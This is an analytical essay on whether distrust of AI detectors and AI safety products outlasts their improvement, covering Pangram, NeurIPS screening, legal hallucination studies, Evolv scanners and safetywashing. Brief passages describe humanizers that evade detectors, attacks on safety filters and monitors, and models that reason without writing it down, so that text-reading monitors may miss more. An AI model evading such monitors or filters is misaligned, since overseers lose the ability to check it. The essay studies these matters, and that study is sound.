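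Pangram's home page, *AI Detector*, advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy" and "An AI detector that actually works". The independent tests support a figure like 99.9% for human text that predates ChatGPT, but not for AI text. Even in the favourable study by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram's overall accuracy at the 0.5 threshold was between 98.6% and 99.3%, depending on the model. A buyer who assumed the advertised figure covered rewritten text from the latest models could be badly disappointed. The product is much better than those of 2023, but Pangram still advertises a single accuracy figure that combines two very different error rates.

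### Why universities kept switching detectors off

The University of Waterloo made the broadest claim, that no product on the market could detect AI text effectively. It cited two studies from 2023 and one from 2024 as evidence that detectors were unreliable, and two from 2025 as evidence that they were biased. One of the 2023 studies was the comparison by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, which Jabarian and Imas give as their example of outdated research. Waterloo's own tests of Turnitin's detector were a good reason to drop it, but they were not evidence about every other product.

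In early September 2025, Curtin University in Australia told students in *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) that it would disable Turnitin's detector on 1 January 2026. Curtin said the change was about trust and clarity, and cited no evidence on accuracy. It was blunter with teaching staff in *GenAI Guidance for Curtin Educators in 2026* (2026), writing that AI use in unsupervised work "cannot be reliably detected", again without citing a study. It also barred staff from using any other company's detector. Curtin had lost faith in detection, or never had much, but it was still willing to use Turnitin's products, and the same guide recommends Turnitin Clarity, which gives teachers some insight into how a student wrote an essay.

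The University of New England, also in Australia, switched off Turnitin's indicator in February 2026 because it no longer had a use for an AI detector, even a perfect one. Students there may use AI freely in ordinary coursework, and the university checks what they know under controlled conditions.

Washington State University cancelled its contract the same month. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, a memo from the vice provost, applied a 1% false positive rate to the 148,547 assessments the university had put through Turnitin in autumn 2024, which gave about 1,485 false flags. The calculation assumes that people wrote all the assessments, which was less plausible for 2024 than for 2022, the year Vanderbilt used in the same calculation. But even if AI had written a fifth of them, there would have been nearly 1,200 false flags.

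The 1% came from Turnitin's own claim of 1% to 2%, not from a new measurement. A detector that wrongly flagged one paper in 5,000, as Pangram did with the scientific abstracts, would have produced about 30 false flags. Davis did not consider this possibility, although the memo cites a 2025 paper by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer to show that even human experts wrongly accuse some writers. Pangram's home page links to the same paper as proof that its detector is the most accurate on the market.

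Davis also reported that a third of the university's hearings over AI use from 2023 to 2025 cleared the student because the instructor's only evidence was a detector's output. University rules already forbade relying on a detector alone, so these cases show that some staff misused the tool but leave open whether the students were innocent. Some instructors made this point when they protested through the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. They had used a flag as a reason to look more closely, for instance by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work, and they asked what would replace the detector. Davis replied by citing false positives, student complaints and the fact that most similar universities did not use detectors.

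This last reason can help distrust persist after its cause is gone. Davis's memo names six universities that had banned Turnitin's detector in misconduct cases, including Berkeley and Michigan State. If each university treats the others' refusals as evidence, a decision made in 2023 can still influence one made in 2026, however the products have changed since. South African universities were moving in the same direction. *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) reports that, of the nine universities that gave their views, some had dropped detectors, one had never adopted them, and many would not accept a flag as conclusive.

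Other universities dropped Turnitin for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Arcadia University in Pennsylvania tried Turnitin's detector in spring 2026, discussed its accuracy at 13 workshops and announced that it would renew. It then read the new contract, which gave Turnitin a permanent licence to use student papers to develop products, including AI. The service ended in June, as Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) explains. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports that the University of Southampton declined to renew its contract over similar concerns, although Turnitin denied the accusations. University College London was reconsidering its use of Turnitin by November, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). Counting every cancelled contract as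 a sign of distrust in detectors would therefore overstate that distrust.

### Publishers and Substack adopt Pangram

Publishers were much more willing to buy. In February 2026, Pangram (2026) announced that its detector would become part of PubShield, a service that screens manuscripts for scientific publishers. *PNAS Nexus*, a journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, lists Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions. Book publishers also use it to vet manuscripts, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), and Penguin Random House has said publicly that it uses AI detection.

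In July 2026, Substack added Pangram, which lets any reader scan a post and see an estimate of how much of it AI wrote. 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’* reports that the scans do not affect how easily readers find a post, and that writers can turn detection off or remove a scan they think is wrong. A ghostwriter on the platform still objected that "these detectors are notoriously, wildly inaccurate". That was a fair description of many detectors in 2023, but the recent tests contradict it on Pangram's false positives.

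Max Spero, who runs Pangram, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) that people often tell him there have been "a dozen AI detectors that sucked" and ask why they should believe his is any good. Spero has an interest in blaming his rivals, but his account fits Tirole's model of collective reputation. Pangram has grown despite this skepticism, and it raised $9 million in July 2026.

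A flag from a detector can seriously harm a writer. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) describes a novelist whose agent dropped her after a British publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram. She provided 11 drafts, character notes and plot plans, but suspicion remained. Friedman argues that such material proves little because a writer can use AI at every stage of revision. If so, a falsely flagged author has almost no way to rebut the accusation, even if false flags are rare. *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (Authors Guild, 2026) notes that publishers have already cancelled several books over apparent AI text and that many authors fear being wrongly accused.

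### The NeurIPS rejections

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view. In 2026 it required authors to write these papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. NeurIPS (2026) then checked all the submissions with Pangram and rejected 178 (18.4%) without review. For another 123, it told the authors to show that they had followed the rule or face rejection.

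Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI text. A paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. In the first check, 28% of submissions scored 100%. The organisers found this surprisingly high, so they looked for signs that the detector was wrong.

The first test used 159 papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, published in 2022, before ChatGPT. None scored 50% or higher. This is good evidence that the detector does not mistake this kind of academic prose for AI writing, although if 1% of human-written papers scored that high, there would be a 20% chance of finding none among 159.

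The organisers also worried that one AI sentence could cause the detector to flag a whole window, so they repeated the check with windows of about 100 words:

| Window size | Papers scoring at least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

Rejecting every paper that scored at least 90% would have removed about 415 papers when the detector used larger windows of text, and about 123 when it used smaller windows on the same papers. Smaller windows give the detector less text to judge, so it can miss more AI writing. When the organisers had ChatGPT write ten whole papers, all ten scored at least 90% with the default windows, seven did with 100-word windows, and none did with 50-word windows. The organisers chose 100 words, accepting more misses in exchange for a more precise claim about how much of a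 paper AI wrote.

Finally, they took ten passages from the 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 alter them in ways that the rule allowed or forbade. Pangram flagged none of the permitted changes but flagged the clearly forbidden ones. Ten passages is a small sample. If the detector flagged a quarter of all papers with some permitted kind of editing, it would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none in a sample of ten.

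Some rejections depended on more than the score. Of the 178 rejected papers, 77 scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with other suspect submissions. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or had not declared it. Authors normally could not appeal these 178 rejections. For the other 123 papers, authors could submit a version history showing that they had developed the substance before using AI.

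An author could reasonably object to being refused an appeal because of a probability score, especially when changing the window size affects the score so much. Someone who wrote a full draft and then had a model rework the prose could also say that the ideas were entirely their own. The organisers accept that outsiders often cannot tell responsible authors from irresponsible ones. They decided that authors who use AI heavily should have to prove the difference, because otherwise that work would fall to unpaid reviewers. This choice is defensible, but better detection would not make it less open to dispute.

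### Edited text

Human writing polished by AI remains the hardest case for detectors. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After the model improved them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For improved abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

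This seems to contradict the NeurIPS check, but the instructions differed. Karr and colleagues asked for at least some changes to make the prose better and more human-sounding, which goes beyond correcting grammar. The detectors were arguably right that a machine had chosen many of the words, but they could not show whether the ideas were the author's, which is usually what a teacher wants to know. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) makes a similar argument about conferences that allow reviewers to polish their reviews with AI.

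Karr and colleagues also ran the AI-written versions through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors, and Pangram and GPTZero then each flagged no more than 4% of them. In 2025 Pangram had performed well against StealthGPT, the humanizer that Jabarian and Imas tested, so a detector that works against one humanizer may fail against another. A student who writes an essay and asks a chatbot to improve it may now be more likely to be flagged than one who has a chatbot write the whole essay and then disguises it.

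The evidence on false positives also has a gap. Testers rely on writing from before ChatGPT to be sure that people wrote it, but writing habits may have changed since. Alex Kirshner of *Slate*, quoted in *The Week*, worries about having absorbed a chatbot's way of thinking, and rewrites sentences until Pangram labels them as human-written. If many people now write a little like chatbots, false positives could be more common than the tests suggest. Testers could check this with recent essays that students wrote under supervision.

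### Lingering distrust or sound judgement

Some of these decisions do seem to reflect lingering distrust. Waterloo dismissed every detector on sale in 2025 partly because of tests on 2023 products, and Curtin barred all outside detectors without citing any test. Both blamed all detectors for faults that had been measured in only some of them. The timing partly excuses them, since the study by Jabarian and Imas had only just come out. Washington State had five more months and still relied on Turnitin's old figure.

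But much of the refusal was of Turnitin's detector, which was not in the tests that found such low error rates, so a university that dropped it was not rejecting a product that outsiders had shown to be better. Refusing to try Pangram or GPTZero instead is a stronger sign of distrust, but even that can be good judgement. At Spero's own estimate of one false flag per 10,000 papers, Pangram would still have wrongly flagged about 15 papers in a term at Washington State. It would also have missed many students who used a humanizer. At a university that allows some AI help, it would also have flagged students for permitted editing.

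The adopters faced a different choice from universities. NeurIPS had forbidden AI drafting, so a detector of AI prose suited its rule fairly well. Substack only adds a label, which the writer can remove. A publisher can reject a manuscript for any reason, without proving misconduct. These differences could explain most of the split between universities and other buyers, even if nobody remembered the detectors of 2023.

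The evidence only partly meets the fourth condition, that uptake stayed low because of the earlier disappointment. The notices from Waterloo, Curtin and Washington State do not mention testing a newer detector, as the hot stove effect would predict for buyers who stopped trying detectors after a bad experience. Arcadia did run a trial in 2026 and decided to keep the tool, but reversed that decision after reading the contract. Because it published no error rates, its initial approval is weak evidence of the detector's accuracy.

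## AI safety products, 2023 to 2026: what is claimed and what tests show

Researchers have repeatedly tested AI-text detectors, but buyers of other safety tools have much less evidence to judge them by. Sellers of those tools promise that an AI system will make fewer false statements, that a filter will block harmful inputs and outputs, that a scanner will detect physical threats, or that a score shows how safe an AI model is.

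### Legal research tools advertised as free of hallucinations

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they invent facts or sources. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Legal publishers were soon selling AI research tools that they said avoided the problem. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on content from its legal database, Westlaw. Casetext said its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts".

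These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which works in three steps:

1. A search system looks through a legal database for documents that seem relevant to the question.
2. The software passes those documents to a language model along with the question.
3. The model writes an answer based on the documents and cites them.

A model that can search documents can look up when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* instead of relying on memory. But the search may return a case that a later court overruled, and the model may misread a case that does apply.

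*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of the tools on 202 legal questions. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools look worst. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no proper source.

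| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model without a legal database, so retrieval did help. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low largely because it seldom gave a complete answer. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to get something wrong.

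Many of the errors were hard to spot. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on car searches as good law and cited the case that overturned it. Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

LexisNexis could reply that it had promised only real, linked citations, and a link to a real case arguably keeps that promise even if the case holds the opposite of what the answer says. But lawyers could easily have thought it promised more, and Magesh and colleagues complain that marketing materials often left "hallucination" undefined. All the sellers overclaimed, because none had published evidence for their claims.

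The study had its own problems. Its first version quoted a Thomson Reuters executive saying that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that he was describing Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which the researchers had not tested. At the time, Thomson Reuters offered that product only to law firms. The researchers tested it in May 2024, and it hallucinated about twice as often as the other two products.

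Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, including some with false premises and some on which courts disagree, so their figures are not error rates for everyday use. With 202 questions, a measured rate of 17% could also be off by about five percentage points either way. Even with these limitations, the measured rates are too high to support a claim of "nearly zero" errors.

### What later tests of legal tools found

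LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study did not cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or the CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released that August. Nobody seems to have published results for the newer tools on the same 202 questions.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a retest. It tested features that compare the laws of all 50 states. Westlaw advertised that its version would "save hours or even days", and LexisNexis promised results in minutes. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, with answers from a survey that takes a team of government attorneys more than six months to complete. The paper also tested STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped to build.

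| System | Accuracy | Share of existing provisions found | Share of reported provisions that were in the official survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it was supposed to find. Lexis+ AI was also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated 24 of the questions for three states at a time instead of all 50, half of the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

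Three-quarters of STARA's apparent false positives were real provisions that the government attorneys had missed in the official survey, and correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers lacked the resources to make the same correction for the commercial tools, so their scores may be somewhat too low. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the context they gave it. The test covers one field of law and a different task from the 2024 study, so it cannot show whether either company's tools have improved.

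*VLAIR* (2025), by the testing company Vals AI, reports a more favourable result. It tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT on 200 research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source. The AI products were 78% to 81% accurate. Practising lawyers who answered the same questions without AI were 71% accurate, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). A seller can honestly advertise a result like that, since a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time may still be more accurate than a lawyer working without AI.

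Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part in the Vals AI test. vLex, another large vendor, agreed to take part but then withdrew, saying the test did not suit enterprise tools. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, so the published scores would overstate how well these products perform overall if the weaker ones tended to leave. It also discloses that at least one participant is a customer of Vals AI.

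Thomson Reuters now runs its own benchmark. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), a post by a company vice president, reports that CoCounsel completed each of 50 complex tasks in under eight minutes, and that attorneys preferred its work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of them. On the other 60% or so, they rated it no better than the expert's answer, and the post does not report how often it was wrong. Alexander does concede that a real case cited for something it does not support can be more dangerous than an invented one because it looks credible, which is much more cautious than the slogans of 2023.

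*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of this research, found that independent studies of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each study measures a different task. This helps explain why buyers cannot settle the matter themselves. Legal research tools therefore clearly meet the first condition for lasting damage, but nobody has shown the improvement that the third condition requires.

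Newer models may not solve the problem by themselves. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) took 5,314 passages in which a court cites an earlier case, hid the court's description of what that case decided, and asked models to pick it from a list. In 1,670 of these passages, he replaced the right answer with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" was correct. Six chatbot-type models, most of them low-cost versions, still picked a wrong answer for 38% to 86% of those passages.

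The most cautious system in the test, a model called Jev that returns probabilities instead of text, did so in 30%. It also answered "none" for 26% of the passages where the right answer was on the list, compared with under 8% for each of the chatbot-type models. A seller can therefore reduce false citations by making a tool decline more often, but customers will find it less useful, as they may have found Ask Practical Law AI.

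### Pieces Technologies and a rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In 2024 the Texas Attorney General said an investigation had found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four Texas hospitals had received the software, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

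Pieces Technologies settled with the Texas attorney general without paying anything. It agreed to disclose accurately how well its products perform and to make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. Nobody has proved that its stated hallucination rate was wrong. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had not misstated the rate.

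A claim that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error is very hard to support, though. To be 95% sure of it, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. The result would also depend on what the checkers counted as severe, so a hospital that did not know the definition could not tell what the company was promising.

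### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells schools, stadiums and hospitals walk-through scanners that use AI to screen for weapons. The scanners don't check AI systems for faults, so they aren't AI safety tools in the strict sense, but they are a useful comparison because their failures can be very public.

The FTC alleged in November 2024 that Evolv had advertised its scanners as detecting all weapons, ignoring harmless belongings and cutting labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners. According to the complaint, scanners flagged laptops, binders and water bottles, and in October 2022 one missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. Evolv denied wrongdoing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*.

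After the stabbing, school officials made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means the scanner wrongly flagged half of the people screened, a school with 1,000 students would stop about 500 of them every morning. Even if one student in 1,000 carried a weapon and the scanner always caught it, only about one alarm in 500 would be real. Staff who search that many bags for nothing are unlikely to keep searching carefully.

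In 2023 Evolv introduced a setting meant to detect more knives. The company told customers that the setting would still miss some knives, raise more false alarms and might require more staff. It also suggested adding conveyor belts to divert harmless items, which made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on. This was a much more honest description of the product, but it came too late for schools that had already signed multi-year contracts.

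The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting what its scanners can do and lets certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. FTC Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel. That right is the part of the order most useful for studying lingering distrust, because a school tied to a contract will keep its scanners whether or not it trusts them. Only schools that are free to leave can show how a visible failure affects demand. The FTC announced the settlement before any school could cancel under it, so the announcement does not show how many did.

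### Safety scores that measure something else

Companies that build AI models publish their scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A rising score may show only that the models are getting more capable, even though it looks like evidence that they are getting safer.

*Safetywashing* (2024) checked for this across dozens of models. The method compares each model's general ability, as measured by ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with its score on a safety benchmark. If the two rise together from model to model, the safety benchmark adds little information. A simple version ranks the models on both measures and calculates a rank correlation:

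correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. A result of 1 means that both measures put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. With invented scores for five models:

| Model | General ability | Safety benchmark X | Safety benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 48 | 61 |
| B | 50 | 57 | 83 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 70 |
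| D | 70 | 66 | 55 |
| E | 80 | 74 | 78 |
| Correlation with general ability | | 0.9 | 0 |

*Safetywashing* found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks correlate highly with both general ability and the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore switch to a more capable model and announce a higher score on one of these benchmarks, even if it had done no safety work. It could not count on the same gain on a benchmark that is not closely correlated with general ability. The term "safetywashing" means presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety.

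A safety score that correlates highly with general capability can still be accurate. A more capable model may well give fewer wrong answers about medicines, which benefits patients whatever the cause. Vendors overclaim when they credit the gain to safety work, or suggest that dangers which do not shrink with capability have shrunk too. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark measures safety, since random scores would also have a correlation of about zero.

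A score can also mislead when the test doesn't measure what it is named for. Researchers call the match between a test and its subject "construct validity", a term from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, sets out several ways to assess it. One is to check content validity, which is whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the subject. A "safety" benchmark made up entirely of blunt requests for dangerous instructions would lack content validity, because it wouldn't test whether a model misleads its user or goes beyond what it was told to do.

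Two other checks use correlations. Scores on tests of the same quality should agree with each other, which is convergent validity, and should agree less with tests of other qualities, which is discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how to put numbers on both, starting from what statisticians call a latent factor model. In its usual form:

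score of a model on a benchmark = (weight of the benchmark) × (hidden ability of the model) + error

Researchers cannot observe the hidden ability directly, so they estimate it from how the scores correlate. Suppose a company reports two mathematics scores and two safety scores. If the safety scores correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.2 with the mathematics scores, they probably share something that mathematics does not. If all four correlate at 0.8, one hidden ability explains them all, and a buyer learns nothing from the "safety" label on two of them. *Safetywashing* describes this second case, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

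A buyer could ask a seller for these correlations, though few would know to do so. They are harder to fake than a single high score, and they take little work to calculate once enough models have been tested.

### Developers who claim less

Some developers do state the limits of their safety tools. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside AI models, and some of its methods translate a model's internal activity into text. The company uses monitors based on such methods to watch its models in use. In December 2026 the team said these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey (2026) also explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company wants them because its Claude Mythos 5.2 model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading what it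 writes may miss more.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an interpretability researcher likewise gives up an earlier belief that the field could provide highly reliable safeguards. Developers of filters have made similar admissions, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a Google DeepMind paper in which known attacks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method.

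Careful developers can still overstate a test. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published on 7 April 2026, described attempts by testers to defeat the company's monitoring system. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that the testers had attacked only one key component of it. Turnitin made the same error with its laboratory figures, but on a larger scale, and took longer to correct it.

Universities held Turnitin's correction against it, but candour can also win trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, published in August 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that his initial scepticism about Anthropic's risk reports had been wrong. The latest report disclosed faults that Anthropic did not have to reveal, and it left him with a moderately better opinion of the company, provided that the company was not hiding worse faults. He is only one reader, and more willing than most to work through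 a 186-page report.

A company whose only product is a monitor would find it harder to admit that the monitor is not reliable enough. Anthropic uses its monitors on its own models and earns its money from the models, so the admission does it less harm. Modest claims are also no more credible as a signal of quality than boastful ones, since a bad seller can copy them.

### Too much trust before too little

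There seems to be no independent survey or purchasing record that shows buyers abandoning AI safety tools in 2025 or 2026. This may be because trust has held up or because nobody has measured it.

The limited evidence points more towards excessive trust. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the total, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. The count includes people who represented themselves. When it was still in the hundreds, Afane and colleagues noted that most incidents came from consumer chatbots, not legal research products. The count may also have risen because more people use AI and judges look harder for errors. Still, after three years of publicity, many people evidently file AI output without reading the cases it cites.

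A legal publisher's name on a product may even make this worse. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a lawyer who had practised for 40 years without a disciplinary record. A member of his staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, a legal publisher's AI tool, which produced a first draft of an appeal brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The brief cited real authorities but contained three quotations that did not appear in them. It also said the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. The lawyer admitted that the false quotations came from the AI and that he had not checked them properly.

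The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. The court cited the study by Magesh and colleagues and warned that lawyers must understand a tool's risks even when it comes from "trusted legal technology providers". His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, more than a year after that study first appeared. The published error rates for the same company's other tools had evidently not made him cautious.

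Sensible users can develop this kind of trust because a safety tool is a credence good and its misses are hard to see. Suppose a lawyer checks a new tool's first two answers carefully and stops checking if both are sound. If the tool hallucinates in 17% of its answers, both will be sound 69% of the time. One or two of the next ten answers, which the lawyer does not check, will probably be wrong. A better tool makes fewer errors, but they are also harder to notice. At a 5% error rate, 90% of lawyers would find nothing wrong in their first two checks. Early success therefore stops the user from learning more, as early failure does in the hot stove effect.

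Refusal would then come later, after an obvious failure such as a stabbing or a court order. But even that does not always lead to refusal. In the Evolv case, school officials first responded by turning up the sensitivity. In *Farris*, the court penalized the lawyer, and the seller was not a party. If users are blamed when a tool fails, its seller may lose few customers.

The Sixth Circuit wrote that lawyers must verify their citations whatever tools they use, and Demir reports that Texas and the State Bar of California have proposed similar rules. The duty is reasonable while tools make as many errors as they do now. But it also weakens the reward for accuracy, because a lawyer who must read every cited case anyway saves only a little more time with a tool that is wrong 1% of the time than with one that is wrong 5% of the time.

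Some users have seen AI tools fail and still find uses for them. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports interviews with American public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer. One said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis produced reasonable-sounding text but often cited cases that did not support it. Another asked ChatGPT for a section of Washington State's code and got a wrong answer, but found the right one fairly quickly by "babysitting it". These few accounts can't show how common such experiences are, but they describe people who use AI for what they can check and distrust it for the rest. The test results roughly support that approach.

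## Outside tests, audits and certificates as proof

A bad seller can copy an honest seller's advertisement, even a modest one, so honest sellers need evidence that is harder to copy. They can let an outsider test the product, obtain a certificate, or publish a proof that buyers can check themselves. The value of each depends on who pays, who chooses the test, who may publish the result and what the buyer can verify. For a claim about error rates, it also depends on the size of the test.

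### How many cases a claim needs

A tool that makes no errors in a test may still make some in use, because a short test can miss rare errors. Write p for the true error rate and n for the number of test cases. If errors are independent, the chance of getting through the test without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

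(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, which supports a false positive rate below about 0.6%. To support a rate below one in 10,000, a detector would have to get through about 30,000 passages without an error. An error or two does not rule out such a claim, but it makes the claim more expensive to support:

| Claimed error rate | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
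|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | about 300 | about 470 | about 630 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| Below 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent. Epoch AI took its 495 passages from 99 writers, five from each. If a detector reacts to a writer's style, it will tend to flag all five passages or none. The sample is then equivalent to closer to 99 independent cases, and if the detector flags none of the passages, that supports only a flag rate below about 3%.

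The test cases must also resemble the buyer's own. A university cannot use a clean result on well-known authors to estimate how often a detector will flag students who are still learning English. Buyers of attack filters have a harder problem, because attackers change their methods once they learn what a filter blocks. If a filter stops all 3,000 known attacks in a test, its miss rate is probably below 0.1% for attacks like those, but next month's attacks may be different.

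A seller can run many tests and publish only the best result, as with trials of learning software. A tool that errs in 3% of cases has a 5% chance of completing a 100-case test without an error, but a 62% chance of doing so at least once in 20 such tests. An evaluator could prevent this by announcing each test in advance and publishing every result.

### Certificates that bad sellers can get

A certificate saves buyers from reading test results, but it is only as reliable as the check behind it. In the 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known organisation that certified websites as trustworthy. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* used safety ratings from a service called SiteAdvisor to compare sites with and without the TRUSTe seal, in a sample of more than 500,000 leading websites. His *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified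 sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The gap remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites, so it was not simply because online shops are both riskier than hobby pages and more likely to seek seals.

Edelman's figures imply that an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to carry TRUSTe's seal. He attributes this to adverse selection. TRUSTe did little to verify that applicants were trustworthy, and an untrustworthy site had more to gain from a seal than one that visitors already trusted. If TRUSTe had turned away 80% of the untrustworthy sites it certified, only about 1.1% of the remaining sites would have been untrustworthy, and the seal would have been a good sign.

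TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. But a rejection rate does not show whether the rejected sites were the untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe also pointed out that two of the sites Edelman had named no longer held its seal. Edelman (2006) agreed, but this did not help anyone who had relied on the seal earlier. He also disclosed a possible conflict of interest, since he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

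A 2026 case raises similar doubts about the certificates shown to business customers. Many software buyers ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on the seller's security controls, or for a certificate under the security standard ISO 27001. Delve, a startup valued at $300 million, sold AI software that promised to get companies through this process quickly. In March 2026, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company produced fake evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions for audit firms that rubber-stamped them. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a post by another compliance vendor, the allegations drew on 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, and customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package of certifications.

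Delve disputed the allegations and said its reports looked alike because they used standard industry templates, according to Inc. If the allegations are true, many companies unknowingly showed worthless certificates to their own customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certificates may bear the liability. A customer who received one of these reports would have seen the auditor's conclusion but not the audit itself. Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) argues that even a favourable report can differ from a vendor's actual practices. SOC 2 covers how a company runs its systems and protects data, so even a genuine report would not show the buyer of an attack filter how many attacks the filter misses.

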